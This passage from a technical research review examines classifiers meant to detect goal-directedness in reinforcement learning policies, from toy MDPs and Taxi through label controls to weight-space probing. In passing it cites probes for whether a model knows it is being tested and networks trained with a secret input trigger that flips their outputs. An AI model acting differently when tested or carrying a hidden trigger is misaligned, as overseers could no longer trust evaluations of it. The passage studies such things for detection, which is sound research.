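In a small enough world, we can calculate G exactly. One such world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. There are four policies: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, always stay, and always switch. We assume that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor near 1, so the agent cares almost as much about distant rewards as immediate ones.

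Suppose first that the random rewards belong to states, so the agent collects A's reward for every step it spends in A. The optimal policy is to go to whichever state has the higher reward and stay there. "Go to A and stay" is optimal for half of all reward functions and "go to B and stay" for the other half. UPS produces each policy a quarter of the time, so both of these have G = ½ / ¼ = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" have G = 0.

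These scores match most people's intuitions, but even a classifier given the exact scores would get only 75% of the labels right. Its best strategy is to label the two policies that head for a state "URS" and the other two "UPS". This is correct for every URS policy, but random sampling produces "go to A and stay" or "go to B and stay" half the time, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. No other strategy does better, because these random policies are identical to the ones a goal-seeking agent would follow.

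Now suppose that the rewards belong to transitions, as in the definition of URS above. There are four independent random numbers: a for staying in A, b for staying in B, c for moving from A to B, and d for moving back. In the long run, the agent earns a per step by staying in A, b per step by staying in B, or M = (c + d)/2 per step by switching forever. "Always switch" is optimal when M is greater than both a and b. For a given M, each of them is lower with probability (1 + M)/2, so both are lower with probability (1 + M)²/4. M has mean 0 and variance 1/6, so averaging over M gives

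P(always switch | URS) = (1 + 1/6) / 4 = 7/24

and G = (7/24) / (1/4) = 7/6. The two policies that settle in one state share the remaining 17/24, so each has probability 17/48 and G = 17/12. "Always stay" still has G = 0, because when one state pays more for staying, an agent in the other state should go there.

We can do the same calculation for USS by taking each number of rewarded transitions from 1 to 4 in turn and choosing at random among equally good policies. The table gives each policy's probability, with G relative to UPS in brackets.

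| Policy | UPS | URS, rewards on states | URS, rewards on transitions | USS, rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 0.25 | 0.50 (2) | 0.35 (1.42) | 0.32 (1.27) |
| Go to B and stay | 0.25 | 0.50 (2) | 0.35 (1.42) | 0.32 (1.27) |
| Always switch | 0.25 | 0 (0) | 0.29 (1.17) | 0.33 (1.30) |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.04 (0.17) |
| Best possible accuracy against UPS | | 75% | 62.5% | 60% |

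The "always switch" policy ranks as the least goal-directed when rewards are on states, and as the most goal-directed, by a small margin, when sparse rewards are on transitions. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. It ranks highest with transition rewards because two of the four transitions are moves, and an agent can keep collecting a reward for moving only by going back and forth. The researcher therefore decides whether the night guard who walks between two doors has a goal by choosing where to put the rewards, and the classifier will reproduce that decision.

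The results also depend on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0, an agent with rewards on transitions picks whichever of the two actions has the higher reward in each state. Each action is equally likely to be the better one, so all four policies are equally likely, every G is 1, and even a perfect classifier would do no better than guessing. At 0.9, the results are close to those in the table, but "always stay" is now optimal for about 3% of reward functions, those where staying gives nearly the same reward in both states and moving gives a low one.

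### The experiment with ten states

Xu, Ngo and Soto tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was (a self-loop). They solved half of the MDPs for sparse random rewards (USS) and gave the other half random policies (UPS). The classifier had to tell the two groups apart from the policy and the MDP, without seeing the rewards.

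They compared logistic regression, which weights and adds its inputs as a linear probe does, with a small neural network that had three layers of 64 units. They also compared several descriptions of the policies:

- **The raw policy**, as a list of ten actions, together with the MDP's transitions and discount factor. In theory this contains everything the classifier could need. In practice it is hard to use, because "action 3 in state 7" leads somewhere different in every MDP, and the classifier would have to learn to look up where.
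- **Loops.** An agent with a fixed policy in a deterministic world must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. These features recorded, for each starting state, how many steps the agent takes to reach its loop and how long the loop is. The reasoning was that a reward-seeking agent may travel some distance to a good area and then circle through it.
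- **Self-loops and out-arrows.** These recorded the states in which the policy stays put, and how many other states are directly reachable from the states it visits. Both are related to what Turner and colleagues call POWER, which is roughly the value an optimal agent can expect from a state, averaged over reward functions. In the fork example, if rewards range from −1 to 1, the left side is worth 0 on average and the right side is worth ⅓, because the agent can choose the better of two rooms.

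Self-loops predicted the label best, followed by out-arrows and then distance to the loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04. The neural network was not significantly better than logistic regression. Policies with more out-arrows were more likely to have come from USS, and those with more self-loops were more likely to be random. The results for URS against UPS were similar. Xu and Rivera later reported the same ranking, with error bars based on 30 independently generated classifiers for each set of features.

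On average, a random policy picks a self-loop in at least a quarter of its states, or 2.5 out of 10. A far-sighted agent should stay in a state forever only if doing so yields more reward than anything it could reach by leaving, and this is true of few states. A classifier can therefore do well just by using self-loops to identify random policies.

The derivation of G assumes that the classifier's input is the whole policy. If the input is only the number of self-loops, then p / (1 − p) estimates how many times as likely that number is under USS as under UPS. Two policies with the same number of self-loops get the same score, even if one takes an efficient route to a distant reward and the other goes in a circle. The labels are still exact, but the score could be far from the policy's true G.

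Xu, Ngo and Soto conclude from the neural network's performance that a better classifier would need a different architecture, and suggest a graph neural network, which can take the MDP's map of states and transitions as input. They may be right, because the output of logistic regression on a count can only rise or fall with the count, and even the two-state world with rewards on states needs something more flexible. There, policies with exactly one self-loop score 2, while those with none or two score 0. But the larger model may have failed to help because both models were already close to the best possible accuracy. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing that limit. In the two-state world, for example, no architecture could beat 60% at telling USS from UPS.

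A researcher could check whether the classifier measures G by starting with a smaller world. The classifier's accuracy on origin labels cannot show this by itself. Five states and three actions allow only 243 policies, so solving 100,000 random reward functions would produce about 400 examples per policy on average. That is enough to estimate G by counting for all but the rarest policies. The researcher could then calculate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach and compare the classifier's scores with these estimates.

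Xu, Ngo and Soto also take the results as some evidence that their metric is connected to power-seeking. This evidence is fairly weak, because they chose out-arrows and self-loops on the basis of earlier theory linking them to optimal policies, and half of their examples were optimal policies. The experiment confirms that the link holds in these MDPs, which was not guaranteed, but the result would have been the same whether or not "coherence" was a good name for G.

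A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* pointed out a problem with distance to the loop. If an environment has many easy loops, for example because doing nothing is the default action, even an idle agent reaches a loop immediately. The commenter had used a different measure, which takes the matrix of the agent's transitions under its policy and adds up the absolute values of the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues reflect how quickly the agent settles into a steady pattern, and a lower total means more coherence. In the two-state world, the policies that go to one state and stay there get a total of 1, while "always stay" and "always switch" get 2, so the measure matches G when rewards belong to states. An idle agent in a world with ten states gets 10. The commenter said that the measure suits agents that try to reach a particular state quickly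 and remain there, but had not tested it much. It is easy to compute and could still serve as a second label for the same policies.

### Where the method found nothing to detect

The classifiers could tell both USS and URS from UPS, but they could not tell USS from URS. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this failure a little surprising given the classifiers' success with UPS, but also unsurprising because USS and URS had given very similar results in their MDPs. The two findings are consistent. If sparse rewards (USS) and dense rewards (URS) lead to nearly the same policies, both will differ from random policies (UPS) in the same way, and almost nothing will distinguish them from each other. In the two-state world, even the best possible classifier could tell USS from URS with only 54% accuracy.

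The likely cause is that USS is only mildly sparse. With 40 transitions and k anywhere from 1 to 40, a typical "sparse" reward function has about 20 random rewards, enough to make it behave like a dense one. The post suggests that detecting the effect of sparsity would require a more complicated environment, a more sophisticated classifier or both, except in extreme cases such as comparing rewards on all 40 transitions with a reward on just one. Later experiments by Xu and Rivera in larger environments gave substantial rewards to only about 1% of states. The ten-state experiment shows that a classifier can separate optimal policies from random ones, but it provides no evidence that a classifier can detect how sparse or simple a policy's goal is.

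The other failure came from using less structured MDPs, where each action could lead to any state, with randomly drawn probabilities. Xu, Ngo and Soto drew 10,000 random reward functions and solved for the optimal policy each time. The most common policy came up only one to three times, and sparser rewards did not change this. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies, which would leave a classifier with nothing to learn. The result was similar but slightly weaker when each action led to one randomly chosen state.

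The count cannot distinguish "no policy is more coherent than any other" from a fairly strong difference. If these MDPs also had 10 states and 4 actions, there were over a million possible policies. Suppose that optimal policies came evenly from only half of them, so that G was 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, as in the two-state world. The same policy would still almost never come up more than three times in 10,000 draws. Better evidence is that the classifiers were also harder to train on these MDPs.

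We should also expect near-uniformity here. If every action can lead anywhere, the choice of action has little effect on where the agent ends up, so the immediate reward determines which action it takes. These rewards are random, so the policy is too. This is close to what happens in the two-state world at a discount factor of 0.

A detector that scores 50% in such an environment may be working perfectly, because there is no scope for long-term planning there and goal-seeking can't be seen in the policy. A good score in MDPs with guaranteed self-loops does not carry over to other environments, because the self-loops give random policies an obvious way to fail.

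### Better baselines

UPS is a weak comparison. Almost any organised behaviour looks different from random choices, and if the classifier can nearly always tell the difference, its outputs will cluster near 0 and 1. Small errors then matter a great deal, since raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies G by about ten. Xu, Ngo and Soto propose breaking the comparison into smaller steps:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

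A researcher would train one classifier for each factor on the right and multiply the results. This is mathematically sound, but their classifiers could not learn the first factor.

They also suggest methods in between. Uniform value sampling assigns every state a random value, draws a random reward function consistent with those values, and picks an optimal policy for it. Knowing the values makes the policy easy to find. But if the researcher draws the rewards so that every action in a state is equally likely to be best, the method produces the same distribution as UPS. Uniform trajectory sampling starts with a random path through the environment, draws a reward function that makes the path optimal, and picks an optimal policy for that function.

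A follow-up post from April 2024, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, added a sampling method called UUS, which gives random rewards only to terminal states, where an episode ends. This is closer to what people usually mean by a goal, since the agent receives no reward along the way, as in Wentworth's check. The post compared UUS with URS instead of UPS to avoid a problem in larger environments, where exact solutions are out of reach and researchers have to train the policies. Training may favour some policies for reasons unrelated to reward, so a classifier that compares trained policies with random ones could learn to recognise the effects of training. Training both groups in the same way mostly removes this problem.

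### Near-optimal policies

Real agents are rarely optimal for anything, so a score that counts only optimal policies would miss most of them. Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest drawing a percentage m, biased towards high values, and then sampling a policy that earns m% of the best possible reward, for example by stopping training early. This fails when the best possible reward is negative. If it is −0.2, then 90% of it is −0.18, which no policy can achieve. In the two-state world with rewards on states, both rewards are negative a quarter of the time.

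Xu and Rivera use a tolerance instead. They draw a number ε and sample a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum. In the two-state world with rewards on states, suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and we choose at random among all policies whose average reward per step is within 0.1 of the best. "Always stay" and "always switch" now qualify when A and B give nearly the same reward, so their G rises from 0 to 0.22, while G for the two policies that settle in one state falls from 2 to 1.78. The best possible accuracy drops from 75% to about 69%. With a tolerance of 2, every policy would qualify for every reward function, and G would be 1 for all of them. The tolerance therefore makes the score fairer to imperfect agents but weakens the contrast that the classifier depends on.

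Xu and Rivera's appendix summarises the method with a slightly different last step, which samples an ε-greedy policy (one that usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a random one). This adds mistakes to an optimal policy, whereas the tolerance selects a policy that may be good in a quite different way. UPS policies always take the same action in a given state, so a classifier given action probabilities could identify the ε-greedy policies by their randomness alone. Recording only one action per state for both groups would prevent this.

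A researcher could also test the classifier G on imperfect policies, made by replacing more and more of an optimal policy's actions with random ones, as MacDermott and colleagues did for MEG. If G's score does not fall steadily on average as the policies become more random, G is probably responding to something else.

It is harder to match the quality of the two groups when policies are trained rather than solved for exactly. The follow-up post trained its UUS and URS policies for the same number of episodes, but its author later thought it might have been better to match how well each policy did on its own reward function, measured on a common scale. Some reward functions are harder to learn than others, so equal training can leave one group much further from optimal, and a classifier might detect that gap.

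### What is exact and what is assumed

In these small worlds, a researcher knows with certainty the transitions, the method that generated each policy, and the best policy for any reward function. If the world is small enough to count policies, she also knows G to any precision. She can therefore test whether a classifier estimates G, and few other detectors of goals allow such a clear test.

G may not be the same thing as coherence, because it depends on choices that the mathematics leaves open, including the distribution of rewards, the discount factor, the degree of sparsity, and whether rewards are assigned to states or transitions. Xu, Ngo and Soto call their model "somewhat hacky and inelegant" and say that changing several of these settings could change their results. Xu and Rivera add that real goals probably concern human concepts rather than individual states. A goal such as keeping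 a promise covers a pattern of situations, and rewards drawn independently at random would almost never produce such a goal.

Using UPS as the alternative is another assumption. Xu and Rivera show that G is closely related to the odds in Orseau's agent-or-device method, with random reward functions in place of agents and UPS as a rough approximation to the devices. They concede that Orseau's version seems more elegant. In practice, UPS differs by giving orderly devices no special weight. A ball that rolls from B down to A and stays there follows the policy "go to A and stay", so with rewards on states it gets G = 2, the same as an agent that wants to be in A. Because the ball and the agent have the same policy, adding simple physical rules to the list of devices would lower both scores equally, and no detector that uses only policies can separate the two, however good its labels are.

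Finally, an agent with a high G may not have the kind of goal that worries people, because it could be near-optimal for many reward functions and still have little effect on the world. Xu, Ngo and Soto reply that short-sighted policies, at least, should score low. They argue that many policies share the same short-sighted action in a given state, so each policy accounts for only a small part of the total probability. The argument is loose, because any action in any state belongs to many policies, but its conclusion holds on average when rewards are assigned to transitions. In that case, an agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to have any policy, so the average G of such agents is 1, the same as for random policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that a larger gap remains, because finding the high-reward areas of a fixed world may be quite different from changing the world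 in a high-impact way.

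## Checking what the detector has learned

A classifier that compares trained policies can label them correctly by recognising traces of training instead of the effects of reward. Xu and Rivera faced this problem when they moved from random MDPs, which they could solve exactly, to Taxi, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning.

### The Taxi experiment

In Taxi, a taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid, collects a passenger from one of four stops and delivers them to another. The taxi has 25 possible positions, the passenger has 5 (the four stops and the taxi itself), and there are 4 destinations, which makes 500 states. The six actions are moving in each of the four directions, picking up and dropping off. The normal reward is 20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other action.

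To make labelled examples, Xu and Rivera replaced the normal reward with random ones. They trained 50 policies with a random reward in every state (URS), and 50 with random rewards in only five states (1%) and almost nothing elsewhere (USS). They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the future reward from each action in each state, and corrects an estimate slightly after every move. After 10,000 episodes, the final policy was to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

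They then trained 40 graph convolutional networks to tell the two classes apart. These networks combine information about each state with information about its neighbours. They also trained classifiers of the same kind to distinguish URS policies from random ones (UPS).

The best classifiers had a test loss below 0.2, where the loss is the average of −ln p and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82, while always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. But Xu and Rivera used every classifier with a loss under 0.6 in their later tests, and a loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of only 0.55. The test set also had only about 20 policies. A classifier with no skill gets at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so two or three out of 40 such classifiers would do so by luck.

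### What training adds to the label

In Taxi, a side effect of training can reveal which class a policy belongs to. An episode ends when the passenger reaches the destination, and no episode starts with the passenger already there, so agents never visit 96 of the 500 states. If the table of action values starts at zero and the policy breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, which is south, as simple implementations do, every trained policy goes south in all 96. A random policy goes south in about 16 of them. A classifier could therefore separate URS from UPS perfectly without learning anything about rewards.

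Comparing USS with URS removes this trace, because both groups have it, but it doesn't remove traces that depend on how common rewards are. An agent with five rewarded states finds a reward much less often than one with rewards everywhere, so after the same number of episodes, more of its table may still be close to the starting values.

### Four kinds of test policy

Xu and Rivera next ran the classifiers on policies from outside the training set. They reported each rating as ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the sampling ratio G. But "URS" is the goal-directed answer for the detector that compares URS with UPS, and the less goal-directed answer for the one that compares USS with URS.

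Taxi agents trained on the normal reward should look more like URS than UPS, because training optimised them for something. They might also look more like USS than URS, because the normal reward is fairly sparse. The classifiers rated them as strongly URS, which fits the first expectation but not the second.

Even the first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Xu and Rivera trained the agents in the URS–UPS test for only ten episodes to avoid numerical problems. An episode normally lasts at most 200 moves, so these agents had at most 2,000 moves, too few to try every action once in every state they could reach. If the detector rates agents with so little training as strongly URS, it is probably responding to something other than skill, possibly the table entries that training never changed.

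The USS–URS detector rated the Taxi agents close to URS however long they had trained. Xu and Rivera see this as a sign that a detector trained on briefly trained policies can work on well-trained ones. But a detector that misjudged every Taxi agent would also give ratings that stayed the same throughout training.

**Agents using tree search** plan each move by simulating possible futures, here with 1,000 iterations guided by the trained tables. Safety researchers often cite this kind of search as an example of what a goal-directed system does internally, so these agents were expected to get a higher rating. The detector gave them roughly the same rating as ordinary agents, but with less confidence. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers generalised badly to policies produced by search. Another possibility is that search guided by a good table mostly picks the same moves as the table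 alone would, and the detector's only input is the moves.

Xu and Rivera removed self-loops from ordinary agents by changing the action, with a 50% chance, in each state where the agent stayed put. They were surprised that the detector rated the edited agents as more strongly URS than the originals. When rewards belong to states, a good policy should stay in the best one, so the edit should have lowered the rating. But the ten-state MDPs suggested the opposite. Self-loops were the best sign of a random policy in those MDPs, so removing them should make a policy look more like URS.

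Xu and Rivera scrambled agents by changing 70 to 80 of their actions, so that they got stuck in loops and failed Wentworth's check. The agents' ratings should have dropped, but they stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera then swapped actions in pairs, so that north became south, east became west and picking up became dropping off, and the ratings still did not change. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something closer to how often a policy stays where it is, and not Wentworth's kind of coherence.

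That seems right for the scrambled agents. The swap is harder to interpret, because an agent that reverses every move of a good taxi driver may end up against a wall and stay there, as would an agent rewarded for being in that spot.

### Two reports with different results

The project's April 2024 post had reported that the classifiers' ratings matched intuition. Its tests overlapped with those in the October 2024 paper:

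| Test policies | Expected rating | April 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Taxi agents | Goal-directed, with a fairly sparse reward | As expected | Strongly URS on both detectors |
| Agents using tree search | At least as high as ordinary agents | As expected | About the same, less confident |
| Self-loops removed | Lower | Not tested | More strongly URS |
| 70 to 80 actions scrambled | Lower | As expected | About the same |

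The April and October classifiers had learned different tasks. In April, the sparse class was UUS, with rewards only in terminal states, and each policy trained for 1,000 episodes. In October, it was USS, with rewards in a random 1% of states, and each policy trained for 10,000 episodes.

This could explain the conflict. Xu and Rivera suggest that ordinary agents look like URS because they can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas an agent with random sparse rewards can return to a rewarded state repeatedly. A UUS agent also gets its reward once, at the end of the episode, so it should resemble a Taxi agent more closely. The scrambled agents also fit this explanation, since an agent stuck in a loop never reaches a terminal state and so looks unlike UUS, but might look like a USS agent circling through a reward.

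But the opposite results would have been just as easy to explain. If the October agents had been classified as USS, one could have said that the normal reward is sparse, which was the original prediction. If the scrambled agents had scored lower in October, that would have counted as a success. If they had scored the same in April, one could have said that 75 changes out of 500 leave most of the policy intact. With agreed labels, at least some of these results would count as errors.

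We can't work out from the definition of G what its value should be for the scrambled agents. A policy with 75 bad actions is almost never near-optimal for either a sparse or a dense reward. G is then one tiny probability divided by another, and the training data contain almost no evidence from which the classifier could learn which is larger. Neither the April success nor the October failure shows whether the classifiers estimate G correctly.

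Xu and Rivera also considered whether Wentworth's definition was at fault. Without immediate payoffs, an action's value should equal the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Every 400 episodes, they measured the gap between these two values in an ordinary Taxi agent's table. The gap grew with training, which they took as a sign that the zero-payoff assumption is very strong, though they conceded that the comparison was probably unfair.

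The test is unfair because the gap had to grow. In a fully trained table, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the gap between the action's value and that discounted value is the size of the immediate reward. That is 1 for most moves and 10 for most pick-ups and drop-offs, or about 4 on average over the six actions. If the table starts at zero, the gap also starts at zero. Any agent that learned the normal reward properly would show the same rise, so the result is no reason to dismiss the failed scrambling test.

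### Remove giveaway features

A researcher can rule out some confounds without settling what goal-directedness is. The easiest step is to keep obvious clues out of the detector's input. Xu and Rivera noticed that the entries in their USS tables were much smaller than those in their URS tables, so they gave the classifiers only the policies.

Some of this difference would remain even with perfect training, because the best of 500 random rewards between −1 and 1 averages 0.996, while the best of five averages 0.67. But dividing every reward by ten shrinks every entry in the table without changing the best policy, so the size of the entries can't be what makes an agent goal-directed.

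Other clues are harder to remove because they are mixed in with the rest of the input. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart in a language model. The format of the questions was enough to separate the three perfectly. The paper recommends using regression to remove whatever the format features can predict, then retraining the probe on what remains.

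In Taxi, one could regress out the number of states where a policy stays put, then test the detector again. If it fails, it relied mostly on that count. This would not prove that the count is a confound, because sparse rewards may cause agents to stay put more often, and the regression would remove that effect too.

### Match the groups

Equal training doesn't guarantee equal skill, so it is better to match the two classes by performance. Taxi has only 3,000 combinations of state and action, so an ordinary laptop can solve it exactly in seconds, although Xu and Rivera describe it as an environment where exact solutions are intractable. A researcher can calculate the best possible reward for each random reward function, measure what share of it each trained policy earns, and choose policies so that this share has the same distribution in both classes.

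A researcher can also train a second detector on exactly optimal policies, which carry no traces of Q-learning. If the two detectors disagree about the same test policies, how the training examples were made is affecting the ratings. This is probably the most useful experiment missing from the Taxi work.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how to match groups of texts. Probes trained to tell whether a model is being tested can reach almost 100% accuracy when the test prompts look like benchmark questions and the others look like casual chat. The researchers matched prompt lengths and removed artefacts such as "Answer:" fields. They also built a training set in which both formats appeared in both classes, so format no longer predicted the label.

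Xu and Rivera added policies made with tree search to half of the USS and URS datasets to stop the classifiers from measuring how much optimisation a policy had received. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that tree search is no longer a new kind of policy for those classifiers.

### Edit the policies in both directions

The scrambling test checked whether a detector's rating falls when it should. Validation also requires edits that should not change the rating, because otherwise nobody knows how much the rating varies from noise alone.

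*CG-Probes* (2026) tested probes that grade patients' questions to a medical chatbot. Changing a question so that it deserved a different grade moved the probe's score more than rephrasing it did, by a factor of 3.7 for one type of grade and 6.2 for another. The score moved in the right direction in 94% to 99% of cases.

In Taxi, some edits to the agent's policy clearly should not change the URS–UPS rating. One is to randomise the actions in the 96 states that no episode reaches, which can't affect anything the agent does. If the rating changes a lot, it depends on leftovers from training. Another such edit is to replace one shortest route with another of the same length, such as east then south instead of south then east, where no reward depends on the choice.

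Edits that should change the detector's rating are harder to test with, because the correct rating usually depends on the definition. One exception is replacing every action with a random one. This produces a UPS policy by construction, so a URS–UPS detector must rate it as UPS. If the detector still gives a high URS rating when 90% of the actions are random, it is relying on very little of the policy.

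### Train on shuffled labels

A detector can also do well because it is flexible enough to memorise its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always be tag 17. The model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity:

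| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

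*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing different models.

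Many recent studies use a simpler version that shuffles the labels across individual examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels. If the probe then does better than chance on the test set, something is wrong with the procedure.

Xu and Rivera selected their Taxi classifiers by test loss, and according to the April post, graph networks converged in only about one run in eight. A valuable check would therefore be to shuffle the labels on the 100 policies, repeat the whole procedure and count how many classifiers reach a test loss below 0.6. If almost as many do so as with the real labels, the selection is mostly picking classifiers that did well by chance.

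Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the confound. If undertraining is the confound, a detector that responds only to undertraining will score well on the real labels and at chance on shuffled ones, as a good detector would.

A more careful shuffle can control for a feature that predicts the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's hidden states lead to success. The success rate differed by position in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between labels and position but removed any others. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen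 2.5 7B. For Taxi, one could group the policies by performance and shuffle the labels within each group. A detector that can't beat this control is probably measuring performance.

### Vary the seeds and settings

Xu and Rivera averaged their ratings over 30 to 40 classifiers and gave error bars, which show how much the classifiers differ from one another. If all the classifiers learned from the same 100 policies, they can share a confound, and the error bars will still be small. It is better to also generate new policies with new random seeds. *Refit the Probe* (2026) varied both the labels and the models in its shuffled-label control, using ten shuffles across three separately trained models.

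In Taxi, giving rewards to 10% of states instead of 1% moved the ratings of all the test policies significantly closer to USS. A claim that Taxi agents are "dense" or "sparse" therefore depends on the share of states that the researcher chose to reward. URS–UPS classifiers with a higher test loss also tended to rate tree search below the ordinary agents, whereas the two scored about the same in the main results.

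### Fix the predictions in advance

None of these checks helps much if the researcher decides what a result means after seeing it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for recording predictions and analyses beforehand. It says cheap, quick experiments need this more, because researchers can easily keep trying variations until one works. This is its reply to the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The Taxi experiments take about three hours on a laptop, so there is the same temptation to keep trying variations.

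*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used this approach to test a probe meant to identify, from a language model's activations, the path the model did not choose in a small symbolic world. Sion fixed the criterion in advance and ran the probe once on sealed test data. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

In follow-up work labelled as exploratory, Sion found that one design let anyone who knew the chosen path work out the other by elimination. A new design used pairs of worlds that blocked this shortcut. With this design, the probe scored 52.1%, where chance is 50%, although it passed positive controls, in which the signal is known to be present. Sion concludes only that this probe did not find such a representation, not that the model lacks one.

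For Taxi, one could predict in advance that randomising the unreachable states should leave the rating unchanged, that randomising everything should produce a UPS rating, and that ordinary agents should be closer to UUS than to USS because they receive their main reward once. The last prediction would test the explanation of the two reports. A sparsity detector ought to recognise policies that are exactly optimal for a single rewarded state, so these could serve as a positive control.

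### When the labels are perfect and detection still fails

A detector can also fail when its labels are beyond dispute. In an experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard, neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers could identify from a network's raw weights which of two tasks it had learned. Each task was to separate two clusters of points, whose means and variances differed between the tasks. The tasks were simple enough to guarantee that training would succeed, so each network had learned the task named by its label.

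Their explanation is multiple realisability, meaning that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. If they are right, there may be no common pattern for a classifier to find.

A simpler explanation is that raw weights are a poor input. A network's hidden units have no natural order. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) explains that rearranging them changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 32 units can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

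A linear classifier applied to a network's parameters can fail because the hidden units can be listed in any order. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and each adds to the output the amount by which the input exceeds its threshold. Network A has thresholds of 1 and 5, and network B has thresholds of 3 and 3. They compute different functions, since an input of 3 gives 2 in A and 0 in B. Listing A's units in the other order gives (5, 1) and doesn't change its behaviour. But a linear classifier's score for (3, 3) is always the average of its scores for (1, 5) and (5, 1), so it can't put both versions of A on one side of a cut-off and B on the other. The size of the gap between the thresholds does separate them, because it is 4 for A in either order and 0 for B.

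Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, measured how much this matters. They used networks that each stored a single image, and trained classifiers to tell from the weights which of ten categories the image belonged to. One type of classifier was an ordinary neural network. The other had a design that respects the freedom to reorder units:

| Images stored in the networks | Ordinary classifier | With reordered training copies | Classifier built for reordering |
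|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14.5% | 21.0% | 92.9% |
| Clothing | 12.5% | 15.9% | 75.6% |
| Photographs | 16.9% | 18.9% | 46.6% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The networks' weights do encode digits, but the ordinary classifier's results could have suggested otherwise. Adding reordered copies of the training networks did little to help it find the information.

Classifiers can sometimes work from raw weights, however. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, trained networks to imitate five simple machines and gave ordinary classifiers each network's 4,364 weights as a flat list. With 1,000 networks per machine, the best classifiers identified the machine 100% of the time. With 100 more complicated machines, the best accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

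One possible reason is that different tasks change the overall size or spread of the weights, which reordering within a layer doesn't hide. Another is that networks with the same starting weights tend to keep their units in similar places. Zhou and colleagues used independent starting weights. On one set of 3D shapes, their method reached 89%, while an earlier method that assumes a shared start reached only 39%.

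Clemens also compared normal networks with networks trained to invert their outputs after a secret sequence of inputs. For one machine, the best classifier told the two kinds of network apart 100% of the time. For another, the best classifier was right only 55% of the time, barely above chance, although the labels were equally certain and the networks were the same size. Rajcic and Søgaard tested only one pair of tasks, so their result may be specific to that pair.

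Their description of the networks as "linear" leaves open whether there were hidden layers. If there were none, there was nothing to reorder, and the weights would point roughly from one cluster to the other. It would then be strange for a classifier to fail unless the clusters in both tasks lay in nearly the same direction. If there were hidden layers, a linear network has even more equivalent versions than reordering provides, but the product of the weight matrices is the same for all of them. Training the classifier on that product would be an easy way to test the two explanations. If it succeeds, the task was readable and the input format was the problem.

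Another option is to give every network the same inputs and classify the outputs. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) does this with learned inputs. The method would almost certainly separate the two tasks, since networks that solve different tasks produce different outputs. But the detector would then test behaviour, which looking at internals was meant to avoid.

Multiple realisability is still a problem, because two networks might use different algorithms for the same task, and no reordering would make them match. But the experiment doesn't show that this is why detection failed. It supports the claim that a goal need not have a fixed location in the raw weights, which is weaker than the claim that networks do not encode goals.

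Weights can also reveal too much about training. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and found that other networks could predict many of those settings from the flattened weights. The initialisation method left the clearest trace. If a researcher's "goal-directed" systems used a different initialisation from the others, a detector could separate them almost perfectly without learning anything about goals. Fine-tuned versions of one language model share their initial weights, which removes that trace and mostly keeps their units in the same order, but each version's weights can still contain traces of how it was fine-tuned.

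## Moving the test to language models

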